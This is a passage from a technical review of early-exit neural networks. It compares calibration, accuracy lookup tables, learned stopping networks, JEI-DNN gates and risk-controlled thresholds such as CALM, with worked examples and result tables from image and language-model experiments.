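| Strange | 2.0, 5.0, 8.0 | 0.55, 0.96, 1.00 | 0.83 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the familiar image exits and the strange one continues, although their original scores were identical. Because the correction can change how images rank by confidence, it could improve exit decisions even when the thresholds are already tuned.

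Step 5 is a weighted average. If wₘ is the computation needed to reach exit m, the combined prediction at exit k is

pₖ(combined) = (w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).

In the team's small MSDNet for CIFAR-100, reaching the first three exits takes about 7, 14 and 26 million operations. Weighting the cat's probabilities of 0.55, 0.77 and 0.96 by these counts gives an average of 0.84 at the third exit. With a threshold of 0.9, the network would now keep processing the picture, because the earlier classifiers' lower probabilities bring the average down. The averaging adds almost no computation, since the network has already computed every prediction it uses.

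Naive sampling takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of classes, so each exit of a 1,000-class network would need over 300 million extra operations per image. Meronen and colleagues rearranged the calculation to do most of the work before deployment. Drawing 50 samples then takes about 100,000 operations, plus a term that depends on the number of features.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

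Meronen and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of MSDNet. They set the thresholds separately for each version using Huang and colleagues' procedure, then averaged the results over a range of computation budgets. This is a much fairer test than using a fixed threshold, because the uncalibrated network gets thresholds suited to its own confidences. They also tested the Laplace correction (steps 2 to 4) and the averaging across exits (step 5) separately. Caltech-256 is a set of about 30,000 photographs of everyday objects.

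| Data and network size | ECE, original | ECE, full method | Accuracy change, Laplace only | Accuracy change, averaging only | Accuracy change, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small | 0.182 | 0.017 | −0.19 | +0.72 | +0.59 |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 0.190 | 0.026 | −0.20 | +0.91 | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 0.178 | 0.025 | −0.05 | +0.95 | +0.98 |
| ImageNet, small | 0.019 | 0.052 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
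| ImageNet, medium | 0.033 | 0.031 | −0.07 | +0.20 | +0.26 |
| ImageNet, large | 0.050 | 0.032 | −0.04 | +0.49 | +0.47 |
| Caltech-256, small | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Caltech-256, medium | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.4 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Caltech-256, large | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 |

The full method was more accurate than the original network in all nine cases, and on CIFAR-100 it cut ECE by a factor of at least seven. For the small CIFAR-100 network, ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.017 and accuracy rose from 69.25% to 69.84%.

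The method's Laplace correction improved the confidence estimates it was designed to repair, but nearly all the extra accuracy came from averaging several classifiers' answers. On its own, the Laplace correction cut ECE on the small CIFAR-100 network to 0.073 but slightly lowered accuracy in all nine cases. Averaging on its own raised accuracy in all nine. Adding the Laplace correction to averaging never gained more than 0.06 points of accuracy, and it lost 0.8 points on the medium Caltech-256 network.

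The networks needed less correction on ImageNet. The small network started with a very good ECE of 0.019, and the full method raised it to 0.052 while increasing accuracy by 0.16 points. Averaging caused the rise, since the Laplace correction alone lowered ECE to 0.015. This is probably because mixing in the less certain early predictions lowers confidence that was already about right. Meronen and colleagues attribute the good initial calibration to the networks' relatively small size, which kept them from overfitting. The same architectures were much worse calibrated on Caltech-256, possibly because its far smaller training set let even networks of this size overfit.

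The method could raise accuracy either by giving better answers at each exit or by choosing better moments to stop. To separate the two, the team used the corrected network to decide where each CIFAR-100 image should exit, but kept the original network's answer at that exit. This raised accuracy, and using the corrected network's answers as well raised it further, for a total gain of 1.2 points at a budget of 100 million operations per image. ECE also improved when only the stopping decisions changed.

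This is the best evidence in the paper that a better confidence score leads to better stopping. However, the score includes the average over earlier exits, so it contains information that the current classifier's softmax doesn't have, such as whether the previous classifiers agreed. Stopping may have improved because the score ranked pictures better, and better calibration could have been a side effect. The same test with the Laplace correction alone would have been more informative about calibration.

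Some confident mistakes remain even after correction. For example, the corrected network classified a picture labeled "couch" as a television and one labeled "palm tree" as a house, both with high confidence. Pictures like these may show both objects or carry the wrong label. More layers are unlikely to help with them, so they may as well exit early.

### Looking up accuracy instead

Confidence can also stay as it is if the network has a table that translates it into accuracy. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, built a method on this called Performance Control Early Exiting. They motivate it with a picture of a snake on a plain background. A Vision Transformer with a classifier at every layer and a threshold of 0.75 exits at layer 5 with the wrong answer, because that layer is too confident. (One snake isn't much to go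 on. The same pretrained transformer was underconfident at most of its layers over ImageNet as a whole.)

Before deployment, the engineer runs held-out images through the network and makes a reliability diagram for each exit, dividing the images into 50 groups of similar confidence. In use, the network matches a new image to a group by its confidence at the exit, then looks up the share of held-out images in that group that the exit classified correctly. If the share is at least the target accuracy δ, the network stops.

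Suppose δ is 0.73 and the first classifier has a confidence of 0.81 on a new picture. The group from 0.80 to 0.82 has 60 held-out pictures, of which the first classifier got 39 right. That is 65%, so the network continues. The second classifier has a confidence of 0.87. Its group from 0.86 to 0.88 has 70 held-out pictures with 56 right, or 80%, so the network exits there. A threshold of 0.73 on raw confidence would have stopped it at the first classifier. (The counts are invented.)

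Some groups contain very few pictures. If the classifier gets three of a group's four pictures right, the group's accuracy is 75% and the network stops, but one more mistake would have lowered it to 50%. A smoothed variant first replaces each held-out picture's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with the share of right answers among the 150 pictures closest to it in confidence. If that share is about 68% for all four pictures, the group's accuracy becomes about 68% and the network continues.

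When an exit's accuracy rises steadily with its confidence, the lookup has the same effect as a raw threshold set at the lowest group that meets the target. It doesn't rank the pictures any better, but it turns a single target into a suitable threshold for every exit. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that this spares the engineer a search over combinations of thresholds, which would have to start again whenever the budget changed.

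One test on CIFAR-100 used a large MSDNet with eight exits and a target accuracy of 73%. Thresholding raw confidence narrowly missed the target, with 72.72% accuracy and an average of 2.43 layers used. The smoothed lookup met it, with 73.97% accuracy and an average of 3.02 layers. Because the lookup was 1.25 points more accurate but used 24% more layers, these results alone don't show which method is more efficient.

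The team's CIFAR-10 results allow a closer comparison, because some settings of the two methods happen to use almost the same number of layers:

| Network | Raw confidence | Smoothed lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Large MSDNet | 92.55% with 1.32 layers | 92.46% with 1.35 layers |
| Large MSDNet | 93.20% with 1.54 layers | 93.19% with 1.60 layers |
| Small MSDNet | 92.61% with 1.31 layers | 92.26% with 1.33 layers |

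For the same computation, raw confidence did at least as well as the lookup, but it needed a higher setting, such as 0.93 where the lookup needed 0.85. On ImageNet, by contrast, raw confidence used more layers and was more accurate at the same setting. At 0.74, it reached 75.08% with 2.82 layers, while the smoothed lookup reached 74.36% with 2.55. With the underconfident transformer, raw confidence was again more accurate and used more computation, and the two trade-off curves were hard to tell apart.

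The case for the lookup is therefore that a user can ask for 73% accuracy and get at least that, without knowing whether the network is overconfident. However, only the groups that exit early are sure to meet the target on held-out data. Pictures that reach the last classifier get an answer however unreliable it is, and the network cannot meet a target above its best possible accuracy. The method also does not allow for chance variation in the held-out sample.

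Mofakhami and colleagues also tested temperature scaling with an ordinary threshold. It did better than raw confidence and slightly worse than the lookup, again at equal settings. They recommend using temperature scaling before the lookup if time permits, but doing so changed accuracy by at most 0.14 points in the six CIFAR-100 settings they report for the smoothed variant, less than the variation between training runs. The Laplace method missed the target at most settings, but it was at a disadvantage because they ran it with a single random draw and default settings, without the tuning that Meronen and colleagues consider important.

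Their most useful result for someone choosing a network is that the large MSDNet with early exits was more accurate than the small one running all its layers, for no more computation. Its accuracy was 73.06% on CIFAR-100, against 71.24% for the small network, and 72.13% on ImageNet, against 70.7%. On CIFAR-10, where the team compared exit rules on this point, the large network was more accurate with every rule, so its advantage may have little to do with calibration.

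### Newer methods, and how much accuracy they add

*EdgeBoost* (Said and Landsiedel, 2025) applies temperature scaling to a small model that runs on a device with very limited resources and passes uncertain inputs to a larger model. When the small model is allowed to decline to answer, calibration improves its accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. *EdgeBoost* also outperforms an early-exit baseline and an entropy threshold. It is about as accurate as methods that train a separate router to choose the model for each input, without having to fit a router on the device. An overconfident model declines too rarely at any given threshold, so some of the 9-point gain may come from the calibrated model answering fewer inputs.

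Kubaty and colleagues list six papers from 2021 to 2026 that try to improve early-exit networks through better calibration. The most direct recent test of this approach is in the May 2026 version of their own paper. They fitted a temperature to every exit of several image networks and compared accuracy at equal computation, with budgets of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Network and data | ECE before and after | Accuracy change at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
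|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.21, 0.02 | +0.54 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 0.16, 0.02 | −0.27 | +1.01 | +0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | 0.18, 0.02 | −0.29 | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | fell (shown as a graph) | +0.71 | +0.54 | +0.07 |

Calibration removed about nine-tenths of the ECE in the first three networks. Over the twelve comparisons, accuracy changed by between −0.29 and +1.01 points, with an average of +0.35. Kubaty and colleagues conclude that calibration alone isn't enough to make good use of early exits.

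The gain of a third of a point is small but probably real, and it has two plausible causes. With 100 or more classes, temperature scaling can improve the order of the confidences. It also puts the exits on a common scale, which helps because the paper's stopping rule uses one threshold for the whole network. If the common scale accounts for most of the gain, tuning a separate threshold for each exit would achieve much of it without calibration.

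Fitting the temperatures takes so little computation that it is worth doing even for a gain of a third of a point. The reduction in ECE matters more when people act on the confidence value itself, for instance when a hospital wants a confidence of 0.95 to mean that one unreviewed scan in twenty is misclassified. Someone who only wants more correct answers from the same computation should expect much less from calibration than the fall in ECE suggests. Evidence from Meronen and colleagues suggests that averaging the exits' predictions would help more.

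## The case for predicting whether further computation would help

Kubaty and colleagues removed most of the calibration error by fitting a temperature to every exit, but accuracy rose by only about a third of a point. They explain that calibration compares an exit's confidence with its own accuracy, while the decision to stop also depends on what later exits would answer. As in a cascade, a confidence threshold sends onward images that are too confusing for any exit to classify correctly, so the network runs every layer and still returns a wrong answer. Stopping at the first exit would have freed that computation for an image that could benefit from it.

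A 2026 paper proposes training a small extra network to predict whether further computation would help. *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) had already judged exits by this standard. The 2026 paper adds a theory, the small network and most of the experiments.

### When 0.6 is as good as it gets

Suppose every exit gave the true probability of each class for each picture. A badly blurred photograph might be 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog, because 60% of photographs that look exactly like it show cats. A picture has only one set of true probabilities, so all the exits would give the same numbers, and running more layers would not help. Yet a network that stops only when its confidence reaches 0.9 would still run every layer on the blurred photograph, because its confidence would be 0.6 at every exit.

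Ordinary calibration is a much weaker condition, because it concerns only averages over the pictures that share a confidence. A calibrated exit could have a confidence of 0.6 on two very different sets of pictures:

- Blurred pictures, each of which really is 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. No classifier can get more than 60% of them right.
- Sharp pictures, each of which clearly shows a cat or a dog, though the exit has not yet computed enough to tell which. A perfect classifier would get them all right.

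Kubaty and colleagues derive how much accuracy a calibrated exit gives up, compared with the best possible classifier, on pictures where its confidence is c:

E[maxₖ P(y = k | x) | confidence = c] − c

The first term is the best classifier's average accuracy on those pictures. The difference is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the blurred set and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the sharp set. More layers can help only with the sharp pictures, but a confidence threshold treats both sets alike.

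Calibrated exits do get better with depth if each exit also keeps every distinction the previous exit made between pictures and adds new ones. Suppose 100 photographs show 60 cats and 40 dogs. An early exit can't tell them apart and outputs 0.6 for "cat" on all of them. A later exit splits them into two groups of 50. It outputs 0.9 for "cat" on the first group, which has 45 cats and 5 dogs, and 0.7 for "dog" on the second, which has 15 cats and 35 dogs. Both exits are perfectly calibrated, and accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

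If we swap the two exits, both are still perfectly calibrated, but accuracy falls from 80% to 60% as the network goes deeper. Every exit can therefore have an ECE of zero even when the extra layers make the network less accurate.

Finer groups guarantee only that average performance doesn't get worse. If each group of 50 had 30 cats and 20 dogs, the split wouldn't improve performance. Predictions for individual pictures can also get worse. In the example, the early exit correctly classified 15 cats that the later exit classifies as dogs.

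Temperature scaling can't create finer groups, because it only rescales the scores an exit already has. Kubaty and colleagues don't have a way to enforce the condition either, and they concede that checking it on high-dimensional data would be nearly impossible. Their theory explains why calibration isn't enough, but it doesn't show how to build a better network.

### Stop if this exit is right, or if no later exit would be

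The practical part of the proposal starts from the decision an all-knowing engineer would make. At exit m, the network should stop if the exit's answer is right or if every later exit would be wrong too. It should continue only if this exit is wrong and some later one is right. Here are four invented pictures at the first of three exits:

| Picture | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Confidence at exit 1 | Best decision at exit 1 |
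|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera | right | right | right | 0.95 | stop |
| Dog in profile | right | right | right | 0.70 | stop |
| Fox in shadow | wrong | wrong | right | 0.60 | continue |
| Blurred dog | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.40 | stop |

Confidence perfectly separates right from wrong answers at exit 1, so its AUROC, the usual measure, is 1. But any threshold that sends the fox to later layers also sends the blurred dog, which has even lower confidence and which the extra layers don't help.

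Kubaty and colleagues therefore compute AUROC against the best decision instead of against correctness, and call the result the early-exit failure prediction (EEFP) score. It equals the chance that a random picture that should stop scores above a random picture that should continue. In the example, the cat and the dog in profile score above the fox, but the blurred dog doesn't, so EEFP is 2/3. With a different score that gave the blurred dog 0.8, EEFP would be 1.

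The classifier still mislabels the blurred dog. This is fine if the goal is to save computation, but it may not be if low confidence would have sent the image to a person.

This target does not account for how much computation a right answer would take. It is "continue" whether the next exit would be right or only the last of fourteen would be. Kubaty and colleagues leave this limitation to future work. Using the target also assumes that the network will later stop at an exit that is right. If exit 2 is right and exit 3 is wrong, continuing past exit 1 helps only if the network then stops at exit 2. The best rule for deferring in a cascade, by contrast, weighs the expected gain against an explicit penalty for deferring.

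### A small network at every exit

Once the network is deployed, the true label and the later exits' answers are unknown, so the decision to stop or continue has to be based on a prediction. Kubaty and colleagues first train the early-exit network and freeze it. They then run held-out images through all the exits, record the best decision for each image at each exit, and train a separate small network at every exit to predict that decision.

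The small network takes the current exit's five highest class probabilities and the probabilities that all earlier exits gave those classes. For the cat picture with three exits, the network at the third would receive 0.55, 0.77 and 0.96 for the cat, and 0.33, 0.17 and 0.03 for the dog. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the picture exits if this number is above the threshold. Each small network has two layers with 128 hidden units. Together, they raise the operation count of a ResNet-34 by about 0.001%.

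The three scores compare as follows on MSDNet with CIFAR-100. The computation budgets at the top are percentages of the full network's computation.

| Exit score | Accuracy at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | ECE | EEFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 71.38 | 75.01 | 75.48 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Calibrated confidence | 71.92 | 75.30 | 75.46 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Small network | 73.27 | 75.66 | 75.58 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

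The small network was the most accurate at every budget, even though its ECE was over seven times that of calibrated confidence. A high ECE is expected because the network predicts whether to stop, rather than whether the exit is right. Suppose an exit is right on 50 of 100 pictures, and no later exit would get another 30 right. The best decision is to stop on those 80. A perfect predictor of that decision would average 0.80 while the exit's accuracy was 0.50, giving an ECE of 0.30. An engineer who also needs to show users the probability that an answer is right can use the exit's calibrated confidence for that and the small network only for stopping.

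The pattern held for the other networks. These are the small network's gains over calibrated confidence, in points of accuracy:

| Network and data | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | +1.35 | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | +0.78 | +0.41 | +0.07 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | +0.80 | +0.47 | +0.08 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | +1.76 | +1.08 | +1.30 |

All twelve are positive and average 0.72 points, about twice the gain from calibration over raw confidence. Kubaty and colleagues also added the small networks to three ResNet-34 models they had trained with other early-exit methods, and gained 0.58 to 1.66 points over calibration.

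The gains are modest and largest when computation is scarce. The 0.12-point gain for MSDNet at 75% amounts to 12 pictures in a test set of 10,000. The reported standard deviations are tiny, but they come from training the small networks three times on one frozen early-exit network, so they don't show how much retraining that network would change the gains.

EEFP predicted which version of a network would be more accurate for a given amount of computation better than ECE did. But the small networks train on the same target that EEFP uses, so a high EEFP is not independent evidence for them. EEFP can also miss differences in accuracy. On EfficientNet-B2, calibrated confidence and the small network both scored 0.76, although the small network was more accurate at all three budgets.

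### A better target, or just more information?

The small network has two advantages over temperature scaling: it predicts something different, and it uses more information, namely five probabilities per exit and the history of earlier exits. To separate the two, Kubaty and colleagues ran a control with ResNet-34 and TinyImageNet in which they trained the same kind of small network to predict only whether the current exit was right.

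| Exit score | Accuracy at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 48.20 | 62.44 | 65.66 | 0.13 |
| Calibrated confidence | 48.91 | 62.98 | 65.73 | 0.02 |
| Small network, correctness only | 49.12 | 63.49 | 66.58 | 0.01 |
| Small network, best decision | 50.67 | 64.06 | 67.03 | 0.26 |

At the 25% budget, the control gained only 0.21 points over calibrated confidence, and switching to the new target added another 1.55. At 50%, the two steps contributed about equally. At 75%, the control added 0.85 points and the new target 0.45. Stopping on hopeless pictures therefore matters most when computation is tight, while the richer inputs account for most of the gain at the 75% budget.

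The control was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but it performed worse than a badly calibrated score at every budget. This is the best evidence in the paper against treating calibration as the goal.

The choice of target made almost no difference when the small network received only the probability and history of the current top class. Accuracy at 25% was then 48.81 with the new target and 48.79 with correctness. The new target was ahead by 0.74 points with the top two classes and by 1.55 with the top five. A single confidence value evidently doesn't show whether later layers will resolve a picture, but the other probabilities carry some of that information. Using all 200 classes was slightly worse than using five, perhaps because most of the extra inputs are close to zero and add noise.

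The history of past predictions helped at larger budgets. Without it, accuracy was 0.64 points lower at a 50% budget and 0.80 points lower at 75%, but 0.15 points higher at 25%, where early exits are weak and their past predictions provide little information.

### How an overconfident network beat a calibrated one

Kubaty and colleagues also made two miscalibrated versions of a calibrated MSDNet, multiplying every exit's fitted temperature by 0.3 to make one overconfident and by 3 to make the other underconfident. The overconfident version had much worse ECE than the calibrated one, but it had better accuracy for the same computation and the highest EEFP of the three.

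The overconfidence itself can't be the reason. An order-preserving distortion had left the exits unchanged, so what matters here must be that temperature changes the order. At temperature T, the confidence of a picture whose top class has probability p₁ becomes

p₁^(1/T) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/T).

The denominator depends on all the classes, so two pictures with similar confidence can move by very different amounts. The paper illustrates this with three images and four classes:

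| Image | Class probabilities | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 0.3 | At T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450, 0.400, 0.100, 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.400, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.380, 0.300, 0.260, 0.060 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.299 |

At T = 0.3, the formula raises every probability to the power 1/0.3, or about 3.33. For image B, 0.400 becomes 0.0472 and each 0.200 becomes 0.0047, so B's new confidence is 0.0472 / (0.0472 + 3 × 0.0047), or about 0.771. For image A, 0.450 becomes 0.0698, but the second-largest value is still large at 0.0472, so A's confidence reaches only 0.594 and falls below B's. If the exit can release only one of the three images, it releases A at T = 1 and B at T = 0.3. At T = 3, A ranks first, as it does at T = 1, but C moves ahead of B.

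At low temperatures, confidence is higher when the top score has a clear lead over its closest rival, which B has and A doesn't. At very high temperatures, confidence is higher when the top raw score is far above the average of all the raw scores. A close rival may be a good sign that later layers will change the answer, which would explain why the overconfident network stopped at better moments. This is a guess, and the experiment covers only one architecture on one dataset, so it doesn't show that overconfidence helps in general.

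Rank changes probably also explain the small gain from ordinary calibration. Calibration could also put all the exits on a common scale, but that would help only if they shared a threshold. Kubaty and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' method to set a separate threshold for each exit, so any gain in their experiments must come from a change in the order of images within an exit.

The effect is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling reduced ECE every time but hardly changed accuracy on the cases the classifier accepted. Averaging five independently trained networks improved the ranking of cases by confidence the most. They also warn against histogram binning because it gives all cases within a confidence range the same value, which makes the choice among them random.

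Their paper also offers a test that fits the control experiment well. If no extra predictor can spot a classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, ranking inputs by that confidence is already close to the best possible. On ResNet-34, a small network trained to predict whether the classifier was correct led to better exit decisions than calibrated confidence, so calibrated confidence missed some useful information.

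### Do the exits fail independently?

For the theory, Kubaty and colleagues write the chance that stopping is the best decision as

P(stop at m | x) = P(yₘ = y | x) + ∏ₑ₌ₘᴹ P(yₑ ≠ y | x),

where yₑ is the answer of exit e, y the true label and M the last exit. The second term should be the chance that every exit from m onward is wrong. Multiplying the separate chances gives that only if the exits make their mistakes independently, and exits of one network generally don't. They share layers, and they face the same ambiguous label.

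If a photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and three exits all predict "cat", the chance that all three are wrong is 0.5. Multiplying their individual error probabilities instead gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Continuing can't help because the exits all agree, so the true chance that stopping is best is 1, but the formula gives 0.625. It therefore underestimates the case for stopping on the kind of ambiguous picture that motivated the theory.

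The formula strictly applies to exits that draw an answer at random from their class probabilities, whereas real networks return the most likely class. Random draws would weaken the dependence, but every exit would still be scored against the same label.

In practice, the method does not rely on the product, because the small networks train on recorded outcomes, which include the mistakes that exits share. The paper's main theorem about the target also holds without the product. According to the theorem, for calibrated exits that divide pictures ever more finely, the average chance that stopping is best never falls with depth. The proof uses the product only to show that "all remaining exits are wrong" becomes no less likely as fewer exits remain, which is true however the mistakes are related.

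### JEI-DNN, a gate that trains with its classifiers

Learned stopping rules predate this debate. In *Jointly-Learned Exit and Inference for a Dynamic Neural Network*, Regol, Chataoui and Coates (2023) added a classifier and a gate to every layer of a frozen vision transformer. Each gate is a small network that decides whether to exit, using four summaries of the classifier's probabilities: the highest probability, the margin between the top two, the entropy, and the entropy after sharpening at a temperature of 0.5.

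In their system, JEI-DNN, the target includes the price of computation. Each exit l has a cost

Cˡ = lossˡ + λ × (computation to reach exit l / computation of the full network),

where the loss is −log of the probability that the exit gives the true class, and λ sets how much computation matters. The best exit for a training picture is the one with the lowest cost. Its gate and all later gates learn to open for that picture, and all earlier gates learn to stay closed.

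Suppose three equally spaced exits have losses of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3 on a picture. With λ = 0.5, adding the penalty for computation gives totals of 2.17, 0.73 and 0.80, so the network should stop at exit 2. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.03, 0.47 and 0.40, so it should continue to exit 3. Exit 2 already classifies the picture correctly, since a loss of 0.4 means a probability of 0.67 for the true class. Under the target that Kubaty and colleagues use, the network would therefore stop there with either λ. If every exit misclassifies a picture with the same high loss, the network should stop at exit 1 under both targets.

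The other difference is joint training. A classifier at layer 10 normally trains on every picture, though in use it classifies only those that didn't exit earlier. JEI-DNN alternates between training the gates and training the classifiers, and it weights each picture in a classifier's training by the chance that the picture will exit there. Kubaty and colleagues leave the classifiers frozen, so they don't address this mismatch between training and use.

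On CIFAR-100, the 14-layer JEI-DNN released most images at exits 5 to 10 and very few at earlier or later exits. The threshold-based systems spread their exits more evenly, including over early classifiers that were overconfident on some images. Where accuracy was at least 80% of the full network's, JEI-DNN clearly outperformed them on every dataset. In one comparison, it reached 82% accuracy with the same amount of computation that MSDNet and similar designs needed to reach 73%. However, JEI-DNN's transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, so its features may account for part of that lead.

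In an ablation on CIFAR-10 where the classifiers were trained once and then fixed, learned gates did only slightly better than thresholds and were less stable. Most of the improvement came from training the gates and classifiers together. This agrees with the modest gains that Kubaty and colleagues got from frozen networks, and it suggests that engineers who can retrain the classifiers should expect to gain more from that than from a better stopping rule alone.

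With joint training, each value of λ gives one balance of accuracy and computation, so changing the balance means training again, which took 37 minutes on CIFAR-100. The small networks of Kubaty and colleagues output a score, so they need only a new threshold to change it.

Zhao, Li and Feng (2025), in *Lightweight Remote Sensing Scene Classification on Edge Devices*, added JEI-DNN's exits to GFNet, a small network that classifies landscapes in aerial and satellite images. The exits improved neither accuracy nor energy use, and they made the network slower on some devices. Regol and colleagues had counted less than 1.12% extra operations, but on a small network the classifiers and gates at every layer added more overhead than the early exits saved. Zhao and colleagues got better results by placing exits only from a middle layer onward, and not at every layer. This is a reason to be cautious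 about the 0.001% that Kubaty and colleagues report, which is also a count of operations and not a measured time.

### Beyond image classification

All the experiments with the small networks and with JEI-DNN's gates used images. Kubaty and colleagues expect the method to transfer poorly to cascades, where the next model may be many times larger than the current one. Predicting whether a much more capable model will fail may require a capable model. This prediction is easier within a single network, because neighboring exits share most of their computation.

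Related methods for language models use different targets. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* trained a classifier to predict whether an intermediate layer's top word matches the final layer's, which requires no labels. When both layers are wrong, this target calls for stopping only if they produce the same wrong word, whereas the target of Kubaty and colleagues calls for stopping even if the wrong words differ.

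Other work applies the idea to models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) estimates how much a model would gain by generating further attempts at a problem. This gain depends on the whole distribution of possible results, not just their average, because another attempt adds nothing if every attempt would be equally good. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) comes closest to stopping on hopeless cases. Besides the usual threshold for stopping when confidence is high, it has a second threshold that follows a schedule and stops the model if its confidence has not risen far enough by a given point in its reasoning. The evaluation covers only mathematical and scientific problems, because existing signals of uncertainty don't work well enough for stopping early on less structured tasks.

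## The case for bounding the error

A threshold that works well on held-out data can still do worse on new cases. Advocates of risk control want to limit how much worse. They treat confidence as a score on an arbitrary scale and use held-out data to measure how much accuracy the network loses at each threshold. They then pick the lowest threshold for which they can show statistically that the expected loss on new cases stays below the limit.

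The limit on lost accuracy holds even if confidence is uncalibrated or uninformative. If the score ranks cases badly, only very high thresholds pass, and the network saves little computation because it runs most of its layers on most inputs. The argument works for any score, including temperature-scaled confidence and the output of the small networks that Kubaty and colleagues trained.

### CALM and its exits for every word

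An early example is *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (2021), which sets a separate threshold for each layer so that early answers agree with the full model's at a chosen rate. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, by Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, extends the idea to generating text. Their system, CALM, runs on T5, a language model that reads a passage and writes its output one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Each new word normally goes through all eight layers of the part of T5 that writes the output, but CALM can stop at a different layer for each word.

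Exiting early creates a problem for language models that image networks don't have. At each layer, the model uses that layer's internal states for all the earlier words. If a word exited at layer 3, it has no states for layers 4 to 8, so CALM copies its layer-3 state upward. To test whether copying does harm, Schuster and colleagues let each word exit at the first layer whose top choice matched the last layer's, which a real system couldn't know without running every layer. On news summaries, this used an average of 1.53 layers per word, and the summaries' overlap with human-written ones hardly changed (38.24, against 38.32 for the full model). A good enough confidence score could therefore save most of the computation.

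CALM can use the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities as its exit score, instead of state similarity or the classifier trained to predict agreement with the last layer.

All layers share one threshold, but it can fall as the text gets longer, because an early mistake can affect every later word. For word t of at most N, the threshold is 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N), where λ is the setting to choose and τ here sets how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends at 0.72.

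The limit applies to the finished text. It can cap either how far the text differs from the full model's output, which requires no reference answers, or how much worse the text scores than that output when both are compared with human-written references.

### Testing thresholds from the top down

An engineer who measures the loss at 20 thresholds and takes the lowest one under the limit may pick a threshold that passed by luck. CALM guards against this with a sequence of hypothesis tests from a framework called Learn then Test. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the true average loss is above the limit ε. If the average loss on n calibration texts is L, and L is below ε, a valid p-value is

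p = exp(−2n(ε − L)²).

This is an upper bound on the chance of measuring a loss as low as L when the true loss is above the limit. The search starts at the highest threshold and moves down as long as p is at most 0.05. Here is an invented example with 1,000 calibration texts and a limit of 0.10:

| Threshold | Measured loss | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.000003 | accept |
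| 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.0007 | accept |
| 0.85 | 0.055 | 0.017 | accept |
| 0.80 | 0.070 | 0.17 | stop searching |

The network uses 0.85. The threshold of 0.80 also had a measured loss below the limit, but the evidence for it was too weak. Testing many thresholds usually calls for a stricter cutoff on each test, and the fixed order makes that unnecessary. To accept any bad threshold, the search must first accept the highest bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. (In practice CALM uses a sharper bound than this formula.)

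The table shows results when the loss in quality against the references must be at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability. Each cell gives the average number of layers per word and the speedup of the whole model.

| Task | Top-two gap | State similarity | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1.73 layers, 3.5× | 5.22 layers, 1.6× | 2.30 layers, 2.1× |
| English to French | 1.96 layers, 2.7× | 2.72 layers, 1.6× | 3.08 layers, 2.0× |
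| Question answering | 1.65 layers, 1.6× | 2.00 layers, 1.7× | 2.59 layers, 1.1× |

All nine combinations had the same guarantee, so the choice of score affected only the savings. The top-two gap used the fewest layers on every task. On summaries, however, it doubled the arithmetic in the writing layers because each check involves the whole vocabulary, though hardware can do much of that work in parallel. Requiring agreement with the full model's own text was stricter. At a limit of 0.10 on that measure, the top-two gap needed 5.73 layers per word on summaries, and state similarity needed all eight.

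### Loss relative to the full network

In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) extended risk control to image networks, aiming to save more computation under the same guarantee. *Conformal Thinking* later applied their approach to chains of reasoning.

The main loss compares the early answer with the full network's answer on the same input. It is 1 if only the full network's answer is right, −1 if only the early answer is right, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the accuracy lost by stopping early.

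When the calibration cases have no labels, the full network's answer replaces the true label, and every disagreement with it counts as a loss of 1. Suppose that on 100 images, early stopping makes seven right answers wrong, corrects three wrong ones, and replaces two wrong answers with different wrong ones. The loss with labels is (7 − 3)/100 = 4%, but the loss without them is 12/100 = 12%. The loss without labels is never smaller than the loss with them, so limiting disagreement also limits lost accuracy, though it makes the network stop later than it needs to.

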